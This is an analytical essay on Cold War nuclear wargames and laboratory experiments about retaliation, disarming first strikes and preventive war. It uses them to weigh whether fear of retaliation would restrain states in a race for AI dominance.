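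Deference may have played a part too. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, notes that Pauly also found players holding back when they believed the president opposed nuclear use. Because some players were guessing what the president would want, and their restraint would last only as long as the president's, it is harder to treat a game as a measure of what the players themselves would do.

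### Opponents who could not answer in kind

If players held back only because they feared retaliation, they should have been much readier to use nuclear weapons against opponents who had none. SIGMA I-64 comes close to a test of this, because neither North Vietnam nor China had nuclear weapons when it was played in April 1964. China first tested one that October. The Joint War Games Agency, which ran such exercises for the American military, held the game from April 6 to 9 to try out proposed American strategies for an escalating war in Vietnam. According to the Hoover Institution's record, it had three teams of about 15 players each, drawn from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies.

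SIGMA I-64 is the one game in which practicality was the only reason players gave for not using nuclear weapons. That fits the results of the wider SIGMA series, played from 1962 to 1967. According to War on the Rocks, the games repeatedly showed that the United States could not win by strategic bombing alone, could not win a limited war, and would not be able to control escalation. If strategic bombing could not win the war, nuclear weapons might not either. But the worry about escalation suggests that players never entirely forgot the Soviet Union, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons on behalf of an ally that had none.

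One game can't settle the matter, so the next step would be to sort all 26 games by whether the opponent could retaliate, and then by whether the players were in enough trouble to be tempted. Ludvik complains that Pauly's scenario descriptions are too thin for this, even in the online appendix, which describes the first game, POLEX I, only as a "Poland crisis". The players' restraint needs explaining if that crisis led to a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but not if the Soviets were only crushing a revolt, as they did in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Nobody was surprised when NATO stood by in those two cases.

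DETEX was a more deliberate attempt to tempt players to use nuclear weapons. It was one of two exercises on naval weapons in crises that Bloomfield (1965) wrote up at MIT in *DETEX*. The designers tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive as possible and to keep the risk of using them low, but the players on the American side still turned them down. According to a passage Ludvik quotes from Pauly's appendix, these players never saw how nuclear bombing "could effectively deter further attack".

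If the players believed the designers' premise that retaliation was unlikely, fear of it can't have stopped them. They may not have believed it, since a player who had spent ten years worrying about Soviet missiles might have worried despite the scenario. But the objection in the record is that the weapons wouldn't work, which has little to do with how dangerous they were.

Pauly classified this passage as ambiguous, but Ludvik thinks it could reasonably count as practicality. He has a similar doubt about EPSILON 72, where Pauly counted the players' explanation as deterrence. The players feared escalation, but they also said that nobody on the team, military or civilian, saw "any real role for nuclear weapons" in the limited action they faced. They also doubted that a larger nuclear war would achieve any political objective worth having. Ludvik would have counted this explanation as both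 deterrence and practicality.

Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable, though not necessarily wrong. The current count is 12 games for deterrence and nine for practicality. If DETEX and EPSILON 72 both counted as practicality, and weren't already among those nine, practicality would rise to 11, almost level with deterrence. The evidence is good enough to show that both reasons were common, but not that fear of retaliation was more important.

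Michaels may explain what the EPSILON players meant. Scholars usually treat practicality as a military question about whether a nuclear weapon is the right tool for destroying a target. He argues that it is also a political question. Nuclear explosions can't deliver most of what governments want from a crisis, such as a respected border or a reassured ally, so the option hardly comes up. A player can reach this conclusion without considering retaliation.

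Players often decided against nuclear weapons because they thought conventional weapons would do the job better. A state that wants to wreck a rival's data centers can reason the same way and send conventional missiles or saboteurs. This kind of practical reasoning should persist even if the threat of retaliation disappears, but it affects only the choice of weapon. Of the two most common reasons for restraint in the games, only fear of retaliation counts against attacking at all.

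### RAND's two Cold War Games

In the mid-1950s, a group of mathematicians and a group of social scientists at RAND each built a simulation of the superpower rivalry, and both called it the Cold War Game. The history *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* compares the two because players in the mathematicians' version went to nuclear war several times, while players in the social scientists' version never did.

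The mathematicians wanted a game they could repeat and eventually use to test strategies, so they reduced the world to quantities. The players jointly managed 19 countries, each with an economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, sabotage one another and drop hydrogen bombs, and they could see one another's boards. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, compared a person playing the game to an analogue computer that takes in stimuli and produces strategic decisions. In one session, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing an artificial Middle East, then occupied both.

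Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and their colleagues in the social science division thought this ridiculous. Their own game relied on the players' knowledge of each country's politics and history, and left them free to act much as governments do. W. Phillips Davison later recalled that players felt a "crushing responsibility" and sometimes found the game exhausting. People who had called for bold policies in their publications and accused Western leaders of timidity were just as timid when they had to make the decisions.

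*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to emotion. It argues that players responding only to deterrence or self-interest would have held back in both games. The mathematicians' game presented deaths as percentages, while the social scientists' game was realistic enough for players to imagine the people they would be killing. This engaged their moral intuitions even though nobody used moral language.

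There is probably something in this, but the percentages suggest a more mundane explanation, which is that the mathematicians had built in a reward for striking first. Under the basic damage rules, a hydrogen bomb attack killed 30 percent of the target's population if the attacker had not been hit that year and the target had not been hit the year before. Otherwise it killed 15 percent. (A third level of attack killed 40 percent in all cases.) So if one side struck first and the other hit back the same year, the side struck first lost 30 percent of its people and the attacker lost 15 percent. Industrial losses followed the same pattern, at 50 percent and 30 percent. Schelling's later work on surprise attack explains why two players in that position might each try to strike first.

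Retaliation in this game was therefore possible but bearable. A player could look up the worst that the basic attack would do and decide to accept it. The social scientists' players faced the same kind of weapons but had no such table, and did not know where a nuclear exchange would stop. The contrast fits the view that fear of retaliation matters a great deal when the possible loss is open-ended rather than a known 15 percent. It also fits the emotional explanation, because the games differed in their players, rules and realism all at once, and one pair of games cannot separate these causes.

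Restraint also depended on who was playing. Ludvik reports Pauly's finding that officials and other members of the strategic elite were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Both groups could read about the other side's missiles in the scenario, so if the threat of retaliation worked automatically, they should have behaved more alike. The officials may have understood better how a small strike could turn into a large one, or they may have been cautious people whose caution had helped them rise in a bureaucracy. Ludvik rightly takes the difference as a warning against using surveys of the public to explain what leaders do.

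### The Berlin players who would not fight

Schelling and Allen Ferguson, who prepared the Berlin games together at RAND in the summer of 1961, agreed on the main point, that the crisis in the games kept fading out. They discussed the games at Harvard on November 22, 1988, during a series of meetings on the Berlin crisis organized by James Blight and Joseph Nye. Gould (2003) published the transcripts in *Living in the Question?*. Both men were recalling events from 27 years earlier, but they had looked over the old documents.

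RAND's earlier games of limited war had fixed in advance which weapons each side could use. Schelling wanted to permit everything, so that the players would have to find any limits for themselves, as he thought the two sides had done in the Korean War. He and Ferguson also wanted to see how the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, would behave in a crisis. They never found out, because the players became so absorbed in their moves around Berlin that they never came close to using the bombers, and the designers themselves almost forgot why they had wanted to study them.

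Ferguson said the most striking result was "our inability to get a fight started". Schelling said that without the control team's provocations, everyone could have gone home at noon on Saturday. Each team thought it was being very tough, but when the two sides later compared papers, both teams' moves looked mild.

Ferguson had no doubt that deterrence had worked, and he said the fear of starting an escalation with no known end pervaded the game. But he said the American team was just as inhibited as the Soviet one, despite clear US strategic superiority. If caution depended on how much damage the other side could do, the Americans should have been bolder. Ferguson's explanation was that nobody on the American team had "a yen to destroy tens of millions of Russians". He came about as close as any of these men to giving an ethical reason when he credited the players with a real sense of human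 responsibility.

Schelling gave a different explanation, which may account for the equal caution without appealing to ethics. When someone at the meeting asked whether conventional forces rather than nuclear weapons had kept the peace, Schelling replied that the players were afraid of casualties on the order of a million. He thought it made little difference whether they also feared 20 or 30 million. On this view, fear of loss reaches its full effect at a level of damage well below what the Soviet Union could already inflict in 1961.

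This supports the idea that the mere chance of retaliation was enough to restrain the players, and it suggests how large an advantage a state would need to escape that restraint. The leader in an AI race would have to be confident of losing far fewer than a million people, so it could allow very few of its rival's warheads to survive.

Schelling thought nuclear weapons were what held the players back. If the designers had declared them nonexistent, he said, the Berlin games would probably have produced "some conflagration", if not a full conventional war. Nobody ran that version, so his guess is weak evidence. But he had watched more of these games than anyone else, and his guess counts against the idea that the players were simply too mild-mannered to fight about anything.

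Others at the meeting suspected that the games' design had produced the calm. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, pointed out that a team's tougher moves tended to take longer to play out than its milder ones. If a team calls up its reserves and also sends a conciliatory note, the note arrives first, so each side looks more conciliatory to the other than it means to be. The reserves would arrive in a real crisis, but they may never arrive in a game that covers a few days. Carter's objection seems strong, and Schelling and Ferguson didn't really answer it. They were more interested in his second complaint, that Americans had been playing both sides.

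Schelling admitted that no one could know whether real Soviet leaders would have played differently. But he found it revealing that officials who made fierce speeches about Soviet aggression played the Soviets as careful people who wanted to avoid disaster. He took that portrayal to be what they believed deep down. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann, however, told Schelling that hearing about the Soviet team's modest local objectives had persuaded him that Americans shouldn't play Soviets at all.

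### A game that ended in nuclear war

Nuclear retaliation was about as certain in 1983 as it has ever been. That summer, the Pentagon ran a game called Proud Prophet, which ended with half a billion simulated deaths. Frank Jones of the U.S. Army War College reconstructs the game in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. The official report is heavily redacted, so he relies on a journalist's account and what two participants, Phillip Karber and Paul Bracken, have since revealed.

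Schelling had suggested the game and directed the control team. Several hundred people took part, from all the armed services, the CIA and the State Department. The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, made the final decisions for the American side, using stand-ins to hide their involvement. No earlier game had tested people so close to the real decision. The American side followed existing NATO doctrine and a realistic version of the nuclear war plan. The other side followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them.

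The war began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to identify the culprit. Soviet and allied armies then invaded, and when NATO's lines held, the Soviets used chemical weapons against its air bases. As the attackers began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of a limited number of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviets replied with similar weapons to stop reinforcements from reaching the front.

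After the front stabilized, when the theory of limited nuclear war held that someone should stop, both sides moved up to larger weapons and destroyed ports and bridges across Europe. They explained their actions to each other over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Strategic strikes on military targets followed, and these also hit cities. Western Europe and Poland were in ruins and the war had spread to Hawaii, Alaska and Asia, yet the continental United States and most of the European Soviet Union were still untouched. Then Weinberger ordered the last step in NATO's doctrine, a general nuclear attack.

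The certainty of retaliation did not prevent nuclear use in Proud Prophet. It seems to have restrained the players for a while, since each side avoided striking the other's heartland long after it had begun striking those of other countries. But at each earlier step, the players counted on a limited response. They expected the Soviets to accept a ceasefire after a few small nuclear strikes, but the Soviets hit back harder. Retaliation deters an act only if people expect the act to provoke it, and the players didn't expect a few nuclear artillery shells to lead to the destruction of their cities.

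Anger may have made this worse. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money notes that by the time casualties had passed those of the Second World War, the players had grown angry and neither side would consider surrender. The Berlin players had been just as absorbed, but they had no deaths to avenge. Emotion restrained players in RAND's social science game but seems to have kept them fighting in this one. Its effect may depend on whether the killing has already started.

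Proud Prophet turned out differently from the Berlin games partly because its scenario began later in the conflict. The Berlin teams had to decide whether to start a war, while the Proud Prophet teams faced an invasion already under way and a war plan that called for nuclear weapons next. Jones stresses how faithfully the decision makers followed doctrine without thinking through its consequences. The game is therefore a better test of NATO's plans than of its leaders' willingness to start a nuclear war, although real leaders would have had the same plans and no better ones.

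Bracken reports that Weinberger and Vessey discarded several strategic ideas after the game, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack. The prospect of retaliation made them more careful only after they had watched it happen in the game. A leader without that experience could have known every fact about the Soviet arsenal and still believed that a nuclear war could be kept limited.

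Other exercises of the period offer less evidence about restraint, because their designers had largely decided in advance whether nuclear weapons would be used. NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983 also ended in a massive simulated nuclear attack, but as the National Security Archive explains, its purpose was to practice the release of nuclear weapons, so commanders were expected to request them. The Naval War College's Global War Games began in 1979 and continued through the 1980s. Their organizers increasingly wanted to learn how a long conventional war with the Soviet Union would go, which a nuclear exchange in the first week would have prevented. If a game stayed conventional for that reason, it is little evidence of what its players feared.

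Michaels has a broader complaint about scenarios in which nuclear weapons are used. Scenario writers usually want to explore what should happen after a leader decides to use the weapons, so they take that decision for granted. But no leader has made it in any war or crisis since 1945. Michaels would therefore distrust any scenario that doesn't explain why this leader, in this crisis, did what none of the others would. This criticism applies less to Proud Prophet than to most scenarios because Weinberger made his own choices, though in a crisis that nobody had come near in real life.

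### From stated reasons to causes

All of this evidence depends on what players said and did in front of their colleagues. A colonel who refuses to use a nuclear weapon because he thinks it is monstrous may tell the room that it is militarily unnecessary, because colonels are expected to argue in military terms. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* draws on the scholar Carol Cohn, who spent time among nuclear strategists in the 1980s and found that they treated humanitarian objections as emotional and inexpert. Given that attitude, three games with discussion of ethics might be a high number.

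Ludvik instead takes the low count as evidence that no moral taboo against nuclear weapons had taken hold among policymakers, because he expects that they would have mentioned one. This would be more convincing if every game had produced a full discussion of nuclear use. But at least seven of the 26 produced none of the five reasons, and players would also have been silent if they found nuclear use so unacceptable that nobody proposed it. Ferguson remembered a strong sense of responsibility in a game where he could not recall anyone discussing whether to use nuclear weapons, so a researcher who had only the transcript might have found no stated reasons to count.

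The same argument suggests that the count of 12 for fear of retaliation may be too high, because players who had several motives would naturally mention first the respectable one that sounded most like strategy. But the count could instead be too low, because the fear may have been so obvious that in some games nobody stated it. Neither error can be measured from the records.

The players also had only their pride to lose, though Schelling thought pride counted for a good deal. They believed they had good judgment in a crisis, their colleagues were watching, and they would have felt ugly for a long time if they had blundered into a nuclear war in the game. Schelling said he would never want a president to take part, because a president would spend the whole game wondering how he looked. The audience may have made the players more cautious than they would be in private, while the absence of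 real danger may have made them less cautious. A real leader who has two hours to decide, has not slept and has family in Washington is in a different position from the players.

The 26 games are also not independent tests, because the same small circle of people designed many of them and some of the same officials played repeatedly. If Schelling's circle shared a horror of nuclear war, or assumed that the Soviets were sensible, the effect would appear in game after game and look like a general law of human behavior.

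The games' most serious gap as evidence about AI is that they gave players too little to fight for. At the Harvard meeting, David Blair asked whether the control team could have given the Soviet side something worth a war, perhaps by telling its players they would lose unless they got the Americans out of Berlin. Schelling said he would have liked to find a way, but he thought it very hard to persuade sensible people to risk the whole Soviet Union for half a city, however the game was scored. The players' caution was reasonable given the stakes, and the designers never managed to raise them. A government that expected a rival's AI to dominate it permanently would believe it already had something worth a war.

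## Experiments that vary retaliation, vulnerability or shifting power

The Berlin games and Proud Prophet had different players, scenarios and rules, so nobody can tell which difference made one group hold back and the other fight a nuclear war. An experimenter can avoid this problem by running the same crisis many times, changing one condition, and randomly assigning players to each version. If the two groups then behave differently, the changed condition is probably the cause.

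Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, point out that researchers can find patterns in existing collections of games, including Pauly's, but can't test what caused them, because organizers almost never repeated a game with exactly the same scenario and starting conditions. The team built SIGNAL, a game about three imaginary countries, to test whether low-yield and other specialized nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Thousands of people have played it. But to control the comparison, the designers gave up the professional policymakers and much of the realism that made the Cold War games impressive.

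In most experiments on retaliation and shifting power, the players are students who stand to win or lose the price of a few meals. Students were less cautious than officials in the Cold War games, so we shouldn't expect presidents to attack as often as these players do. The difference between two groups of students is more informative than either group's attack rate, because both groups share whatever makes students unusual.

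### First strikes with and without retaliation

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, tested what people do when a first strike is guaranteed to disarm the victim. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far and most future income, and can never deactivate the attacker. The attacker gains safety from the other player but no money.

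In some conditions up to 80 percent of players attacked, although a player who cared only about money never would. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of other people's spite, and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, though trust between players could reduce the hostility considerably. Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, likewise found that, as in Schelling's burglar problem, a threat alone can lead people to pay for an attack, even when they have no good reason to expect the other player to attack.

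*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) then added retaliation. In the experiment, 228 students at Monash University in Australia played in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for a dollar. In any round, a player could also pay $1.50 to strike. A player who struck with more rockets than the rival destroyed the rival and stayed safe. If the two had equal numbers, a strike destroyed both, and if the striker had fewer, it destroyed only the striker. Destruction meant losing all past lottery earnings and 90 percent of future ones.

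Equal arsenals therefore put the two players in a state of mutual assured destruction, and a lead of any size made a disarming first strike possible. The instructions called rockets "tokens" and never mentioned war, so a taboo against nuclear weapons can't explain the results. The researchers compared four versions:

| Version | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|---|
| Both start with no rockets and see each other's totals | 29 | 13 (45%) |
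| Both start with no rockets and can't see each other's totals | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, totals visible | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 26 | 7 (27%) |

In the first version, both players in 12 of the pairs bought a rocket every round. They stayed level to the end, and none of them struck. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike. Nine of the 13 attackers struck as soon as they had the lead.

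Those figures don't establish that retaliation alone explains the peace, because the players sorted themselves into the two groups, and people who arm steadily may differ from people who don't. The half-rocket version avoids this problem. One player starts half a rocket ahead and rockets come only in whole units, so the two can never be level and mutual destruction is impossible, whatever kind of people they are. The share of pairs in which a strike occurred rose from 45 percent to 70 percent. The difference is barely statistically significant, but it is the best laboratory evidence that the prospect of their own destruction deters people from striking.

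Players tended to strike when the lead was small. Of the 21 strikes in the half-rocket version, 15 came when the players were only half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half. A player could buy only one rocket per round, so a rival could overturn a half-rocket lead by the next round, but not a lead of one and a half. Stronger players had reason to worry about being overtaken. In four pairs, the stronger player neither armed nor struck in the first round, and the weaker player overtook him and eventually destroyed him.

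A player with a comfortable lead could safely wait to see what the other did. If the same holds for AI, a leader that is a few months ahead and fears being overtaken may be more dangerous than one that is five years ahead. But there were only nine peaceful pairs, and pairs that stayed at peace had more time for the gap between the players to widen.

Hiding the arsenals reduced strikes more than any other change. In 16 of the 29 pairs with hidden totals, one player was ahead at some point and could have disarmed the other, but nobody in those pairs tried. The three strikes that occurred destroyed both players, and one of the attackers later said he had pressed the button by mistake. Players with hidden totals spent about as much on rockets as players who could see everything, but they didn't know whether an attack would work, which stopped nearly all of them from attacking.

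This fits the suggestion from the Berlin games that the mere chance of retaliation can restrain people. It also complicates Schelling's advice that a country should show its rival that its forces are secure. Openness helps when a country has strength to show, but in this experiment it mostly exposed temporary weakness, which the rival then exploited.

The fourth version made peace more valuable by letting the two players divide seven dollars each round if they agreed on the split. A strike ended this trade permanently. The share of pairs with a strike fell from 70 to 27 percent, even though one player could always disarm the other. Trading partners spent no less on rockets than players who couldn't trade, so trade made them less eager to attack but didn't make them feel safe.

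Fear does not explain three of the 13 strikes in the first version. They came in the last round, when the victim could no longer do any harm and the attacker had to pay to strike. The researchers attributed these strikes to a kind of spite, which Abbink and de Haan had not found in their own players.

### Attacking before the odds get worse

A player with a narrow lead in the rocket game has two reasons to strike, because the rival may grow stronger and may then attack. The commitment problem can arise from the first reason alone, so two studies isolated it by letting only the declining player start a war.

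In *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011), 72 American students divided a prize worth one dollar in each period. The rising player proposed a split. If the declining player rejected it, a lottery representing a fight gave one of them the whole prize for that period and every later one, and each paid 20 cents for the fight. The declining player's chance of winning the lottery fell from 70 percent in the first period to 30 percent from the second period on.

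Tingley kept the shift in power the same for everyone and varied how long the new balance was likely to matter. After each period, the game had a 70 percent chance of continuing for half the students and a 30 percent chance for the other half, which gives average lengths of 3.3 and 1.4 periods. In theory, the declining player should reject every first offer in the longer game and accept a generous one in the shorter game.

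The first time the students went through a full set of opponents, the two groups fought about equally often overall. The second time, declining players rejected 63 percent of first offers in the longer game and 51 percent in the shorter one, a gap that could still be due to chance. The gap was much clearer for generous offers, which gave the declining player at least 70 cents of the dollar. Players rejected 61 percent of these in the longer game and 35 percent in the shorter one, up from 43 percent and 24 percent the first time.

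Experiments usually find that people cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Tingley found that they cooperated less when one side expected to be weaker at those later meetings. This effect grew as the players gained experience. Governments get less practice at such decisions than the student players did, although they have more advisers. For AI, the result supports the formal models' conclusion that expecting permanent domination is more dangerous than expecting a few bad years.

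The longer game also made war cheaper relative to the prize. The twenty-cent cost of war was 14 percent of the average total prize in the shorter game ($1.43), but only 6 percent in the longer one ($3.33). Some of the extra fighting may have come from this lower relative cost, and Tingley's design can't separate the two effects.

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) directly varied the cost of fighting. They recruited 470 students at Nanjing Audit University in China for a game with two stages, each with 10 tokens to divide. In each stage, the rising player made an offer and the declining player accepted it or fought. A fight cancelled any earlier deal and gave the winner all 20 tokens. In the basic version, fighting cost each side 5 tokens, and the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80 percent in the first stage to 30 percent in the second.

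The declining player's expected gain from attacking at once is 80 percent of 20, minus 5, or 11 tokens. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has little reason to offer anything in the second, so no believable offer is good enough and the declining player should attack. Each of the other versions changed one feature of this one:

| Version | Value of attacking at once | Attacks in the first stage | Attacks when offered all 10 tokens |
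|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11 | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| First-stage chance of winning is 70%, not 80% | 9 | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| War costs each side 1 | 15 | 71.8% | 65.2% |
| War costs each side 9 | 7 | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Rising player's promises are binding | 11 | 44.3% | n/a |
| Players can chat first | 11 | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same two players for all 20 rounds | 11 | 37.4% | 32.5% |

In theory, every declining player should attack in some of these versions and none should in the others. Players were much less consistent than that, but their behavior mostly shifted in the predicted direction. Many who should have attacked according to the theory took a certain 10 tokens over a gamble worth 11 on average, which is a reasonable choice. Others attacked when peace should have been possible, often because the offer was low.

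Abbink and colleagues treat the second row of the table as a test of a smaller shift in power. They reduced the shift by lowering the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage, which also makes an immediate attack less attractive, so the row doesn't isolate the effect of the shift. A better comparison would keep that chance at 80 percent in the first stage and vary how far it falls in the second.

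The version with binding promises is better evidence for the commitment problem because it keeps the odds of the basic game and changes only the ability to make a credible promise. In the basic game, rising players announced what they would offer in the second stage, but these announcements had no effect. The declining players were right to ignore them, since the rising players offered an average of less than half a token out of 10 once they had become stronger.

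When the computer enforced the promises, the attack rate fell from 57 percent to 44 percent. It might have fallen further if rising players had offered more. Declining players attacked 32 percent of the time when the two offers added up to at least 11 tokens and 60 percent of the time when they added up to less, which happened in 42 percent of cases. To prevent an attack, a state therefore has to make an offer that is large enough as well as believable.

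Talking helped more than binding promises did, which the theory doesn't predict. Players who could exchange messages for two minutes attacked half as often as those who couldn't, even though nothing they said was enforceable. Many used the time to agree on an equal division, either 5 tokens in each stage or all 10 in the first. An offer of 5 tokens in the first stage led to a fight 66 percent of the time in the basic game and 31 percent after a chat.

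The results for the cost of war are the most relevant to nuclear weapons. When war cost each side 9 tokens, destroying 18 of the 20 at stake, attacks became rare in the later rounds. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign for rivals with nuclear weapons. By then, though, rising players were almost always handing over the whole first pot. Any offer above 7 tokens should have been enough to prevent an attack, but declining players often fought over offers they considered unfair, despite the cost. High costs prevented war mainly when the rising player also made the largest possible concession.

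Even in this version, war did not mean mutual destruction. A declining player who attacked had an 80 percent chance of gaining 11 tokens, because the winner collected 20 and paid 9. The researchers kept the cost of war below 10 tokens to avoid what they called trivial outcomes. That makes sense in a study of bargaining, but it excludes a war that leaves the winner worse off than before, which is how most people would describe a nuclear war.

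### Players who could switch off a rival's deterrent

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) returned to the crisis game format in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* to find out what people do when a nuclear deterrent might fail. They ran the game 115 times with 580 players. More than half of the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, and about one in six said they had nuclear expertise. Teams of four to six played the cabinet of "Our State", which faced an equally strong nuclear rival called "Other State".

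In the first scenario, the rival stirred up a revolt in a border region of Our State and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces, and the players learned that it was considering using them first. Each team wrote down how it would respond to each scenario.

The researchers gave each team two randomly assigned cards. One said whether the team had a cyber weapon, or "exploit", that could stop the rival from launching its nuclear forces. The other said whether the rival had such a weapon against the team. Both cards said, in almost the same words, that the weapon was very likely to work, but that its effects would last for an unknown time and the access might disappear. Some teams had only the exploit, some had only the vulnerability, some had both and some had neither.

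No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21 percent of the teams with only the exploit used them, as did 11 percent of the teams that had the exploit and a deterrent that might fail. No team without the exploit used them, even if its own deterrent might fail, so all the nuclear use came from teams that thought they could disarm the rival. If the four groups were about the same size, these percentages represent roughly six and three teams, so the exact figures could easily change in another run.

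This result supports both sides of the argument about the Cold War games. Fear of retaliation mattered, because only teams with a way to prevent retaliation used nuclear weapons. But about four out of five teams with the exploit and no vulnerability of their own still didn't use nuclear weapons, so something else also restrained them. Schneider and colleagues attribute this restraint to the nuclear taboo. One team called firing nuclear weapons "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first", and another impeached its own head of state for pushing to use them.

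Most of these teams still attacked the rival's nuclear forces by other means. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92 percent of those with both cards. Being vulnerable to the same weapon had made teams about half as likely to use theirs in the first scenario, but it had no such effect in the second. In their written plans for the second scenario, 43 teams described a campaign to disable the rival's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on the cyber weapon, 19 combined it with air strikes, special forces or other attacks, and four left it out.

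The fear of retaliation may therefore restrain more than nuclear use. Without it, most players still refused to fire nuclear weapons, but they were willing to attack another state's nuclear weapons, which no cautious official in the Berlin games came close to doing. A state that thought its AI had made it able to carry out such an attack might do the same and believe it was showing restraint.

The players also trusted the cyber weapon more than its description justified. Although the two cards contained the same warnings, teams tended to believe in their own exploit and play down the rival's. More than 30 percent of the teams that had no exploit included one in their plans for the second scenario anyway, and some built the whole plan around it. In the rocket game, by contrast, uncertainty about the rival's arsenal stopped almost everyone. Those players knew that a mistake would destroy them.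 The teams in the cyber game seem to have regarded a failed hack as a minor embarrassment, and many called the exploit the less escalatory option because the rival might not find out who had used it.

Vulnerable teams became more careful. Many strategists had expected the opposite, reasoning that a state that fears losing its deterrent will use it early. In the teams with only the vulnerability, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said that it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Several said they weren't sure their own weapons would work.

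This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how a laggard in an AI race would behave. The vulnerable teams were already exposed, and attacking with nuclear forces that may not launch is a poor idea. A laggard's forces would still work today, but it would fear that they won't work in two years, which gives it a reason to act early that the vulnerable teams didn't have.

To make sure they could retaliate, some of the vulnerable teams gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch, or planned to automate the launch, which was more worrying than a first strike. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on its command system. If its opponent had been one of the teams that considered the cyber weapon a quiet, low-risk option, the two could have started a nuclear war that neither intended.

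The experiment couldn't produce that war because no team had an opponent. Schneider and colleagues left out live opponents and a control team so that every team would face the same situation and the comparison would be fair. As a result, nobody struck back, and no team found out that its exploit had failed. They also made the exploit deliberately extreme because they wanted the strongest possible test of whether cyber weapons matter. They say such a weapon is unlikely in reality unless a country builds a highly centralized command system with very few backups. The results therefore describe what people do when they believe such a weapon exists, whether or not anyone can build one.

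### Retaliation and a closing window together

The half-rocket version of the rocket game comes closest to isolating retaliation, because it removes the possibility of mutual destruction and changes little else. The best comparisons for the closing window are between Tingley's shorter and longer games, and between the Nanjing game with and without binding promises. These studies separately support the two halves of the argument about AI, that people attack more when they can do it safely and that they attack more when they expect to be at a rival's mercy for a long time.

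The AI argument depends on how vulnerability and shifting power combine. A state that is falling behind expects to be dominated later, but its rival can already destroy its cities. None of these experiments puts a player in that position. The Nanjing game has a closing window of opportunity and a costly war, but the cost is certain, limited and small enough for the winner to profit. The cyber exploit also offers a closing window, since the access might disappear, but the side with the advantage holds it. The researchers never varied how long the exploit would last.

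Adding retaliation to the Nanjing game would fill the gap. Suppose that after any attack in the basic version, there were some chance that the attacker would lose another 20 tokens. Without this risk, attacking is worth 11 tokens, while a declining player who waits can get 10 from a rival who offers the whole first pot. A 5 percent chance of retaliation would then remove the advantage of attacking. If the rival would offer nothing in either stage, attacking would remain the better choice until the chance of retaliation reached 55 percent.

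The same nuclear threat could deter an attack easily or hardly at all, depending on what the weaker side expects to receive if it waits. An experimenter could vary both the chance of retaliation and how much the rival would give, and test whether players' responses match the arithmetic. But no laboratory could reproduce the stakes that matter most, because students can't lose more than the experimenter has given them.

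## What states did when a rival could not yet strike back

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, an advantage that no laboratory can reproduce, even though American officials knew it wouldn't last. Mutual vulnerability therefore can't be the only thing that restrains governments. The United States also let China test a bomb in 1964, and the Soviet Union hinted at a strike on China's nuclear sites in 1969 but never carried it out. But governments do sometimes attack a rival because they expect it to become more dangerous, as Japan did in 1941, Israel in 1981, and Israel and the United States in 2025.

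### The case for attacking the Soviet Union

American planners of the late 1940s saw the atomic bomb as a better way to do what their bombers had done to Germany and Japan. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, shows that they planned mainly to win a war and only secondarily to deter one. The planners also believed that nothing could reliably stop a fleet of bombers, so it made sense to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off.

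General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, went further. He was the main author of an official report arguing that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy you, so bombing that force is self-defense even if it has never left the ground. A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini reached a similar conclusion and wanted the country to revise its idea of aggression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, sent Truman the board's report with brackets around the relevant paragraphs and a note that the choice was political. Defense Secretary James Forrestal's covering letter called such an attack "retaliation", although the enemy would not yet have attacked.

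Many civilians held similar views. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) reports that William Laurence, the science correspondent of the New York Times, proposed in 1948 telling the Soviets to shut their atomic plants or face all-out nuclear war. Winston Churchill wanted to threaten the same plants to force Soviet troops out of East Germany. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had already written in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make nuclear weapons before it made much progress.

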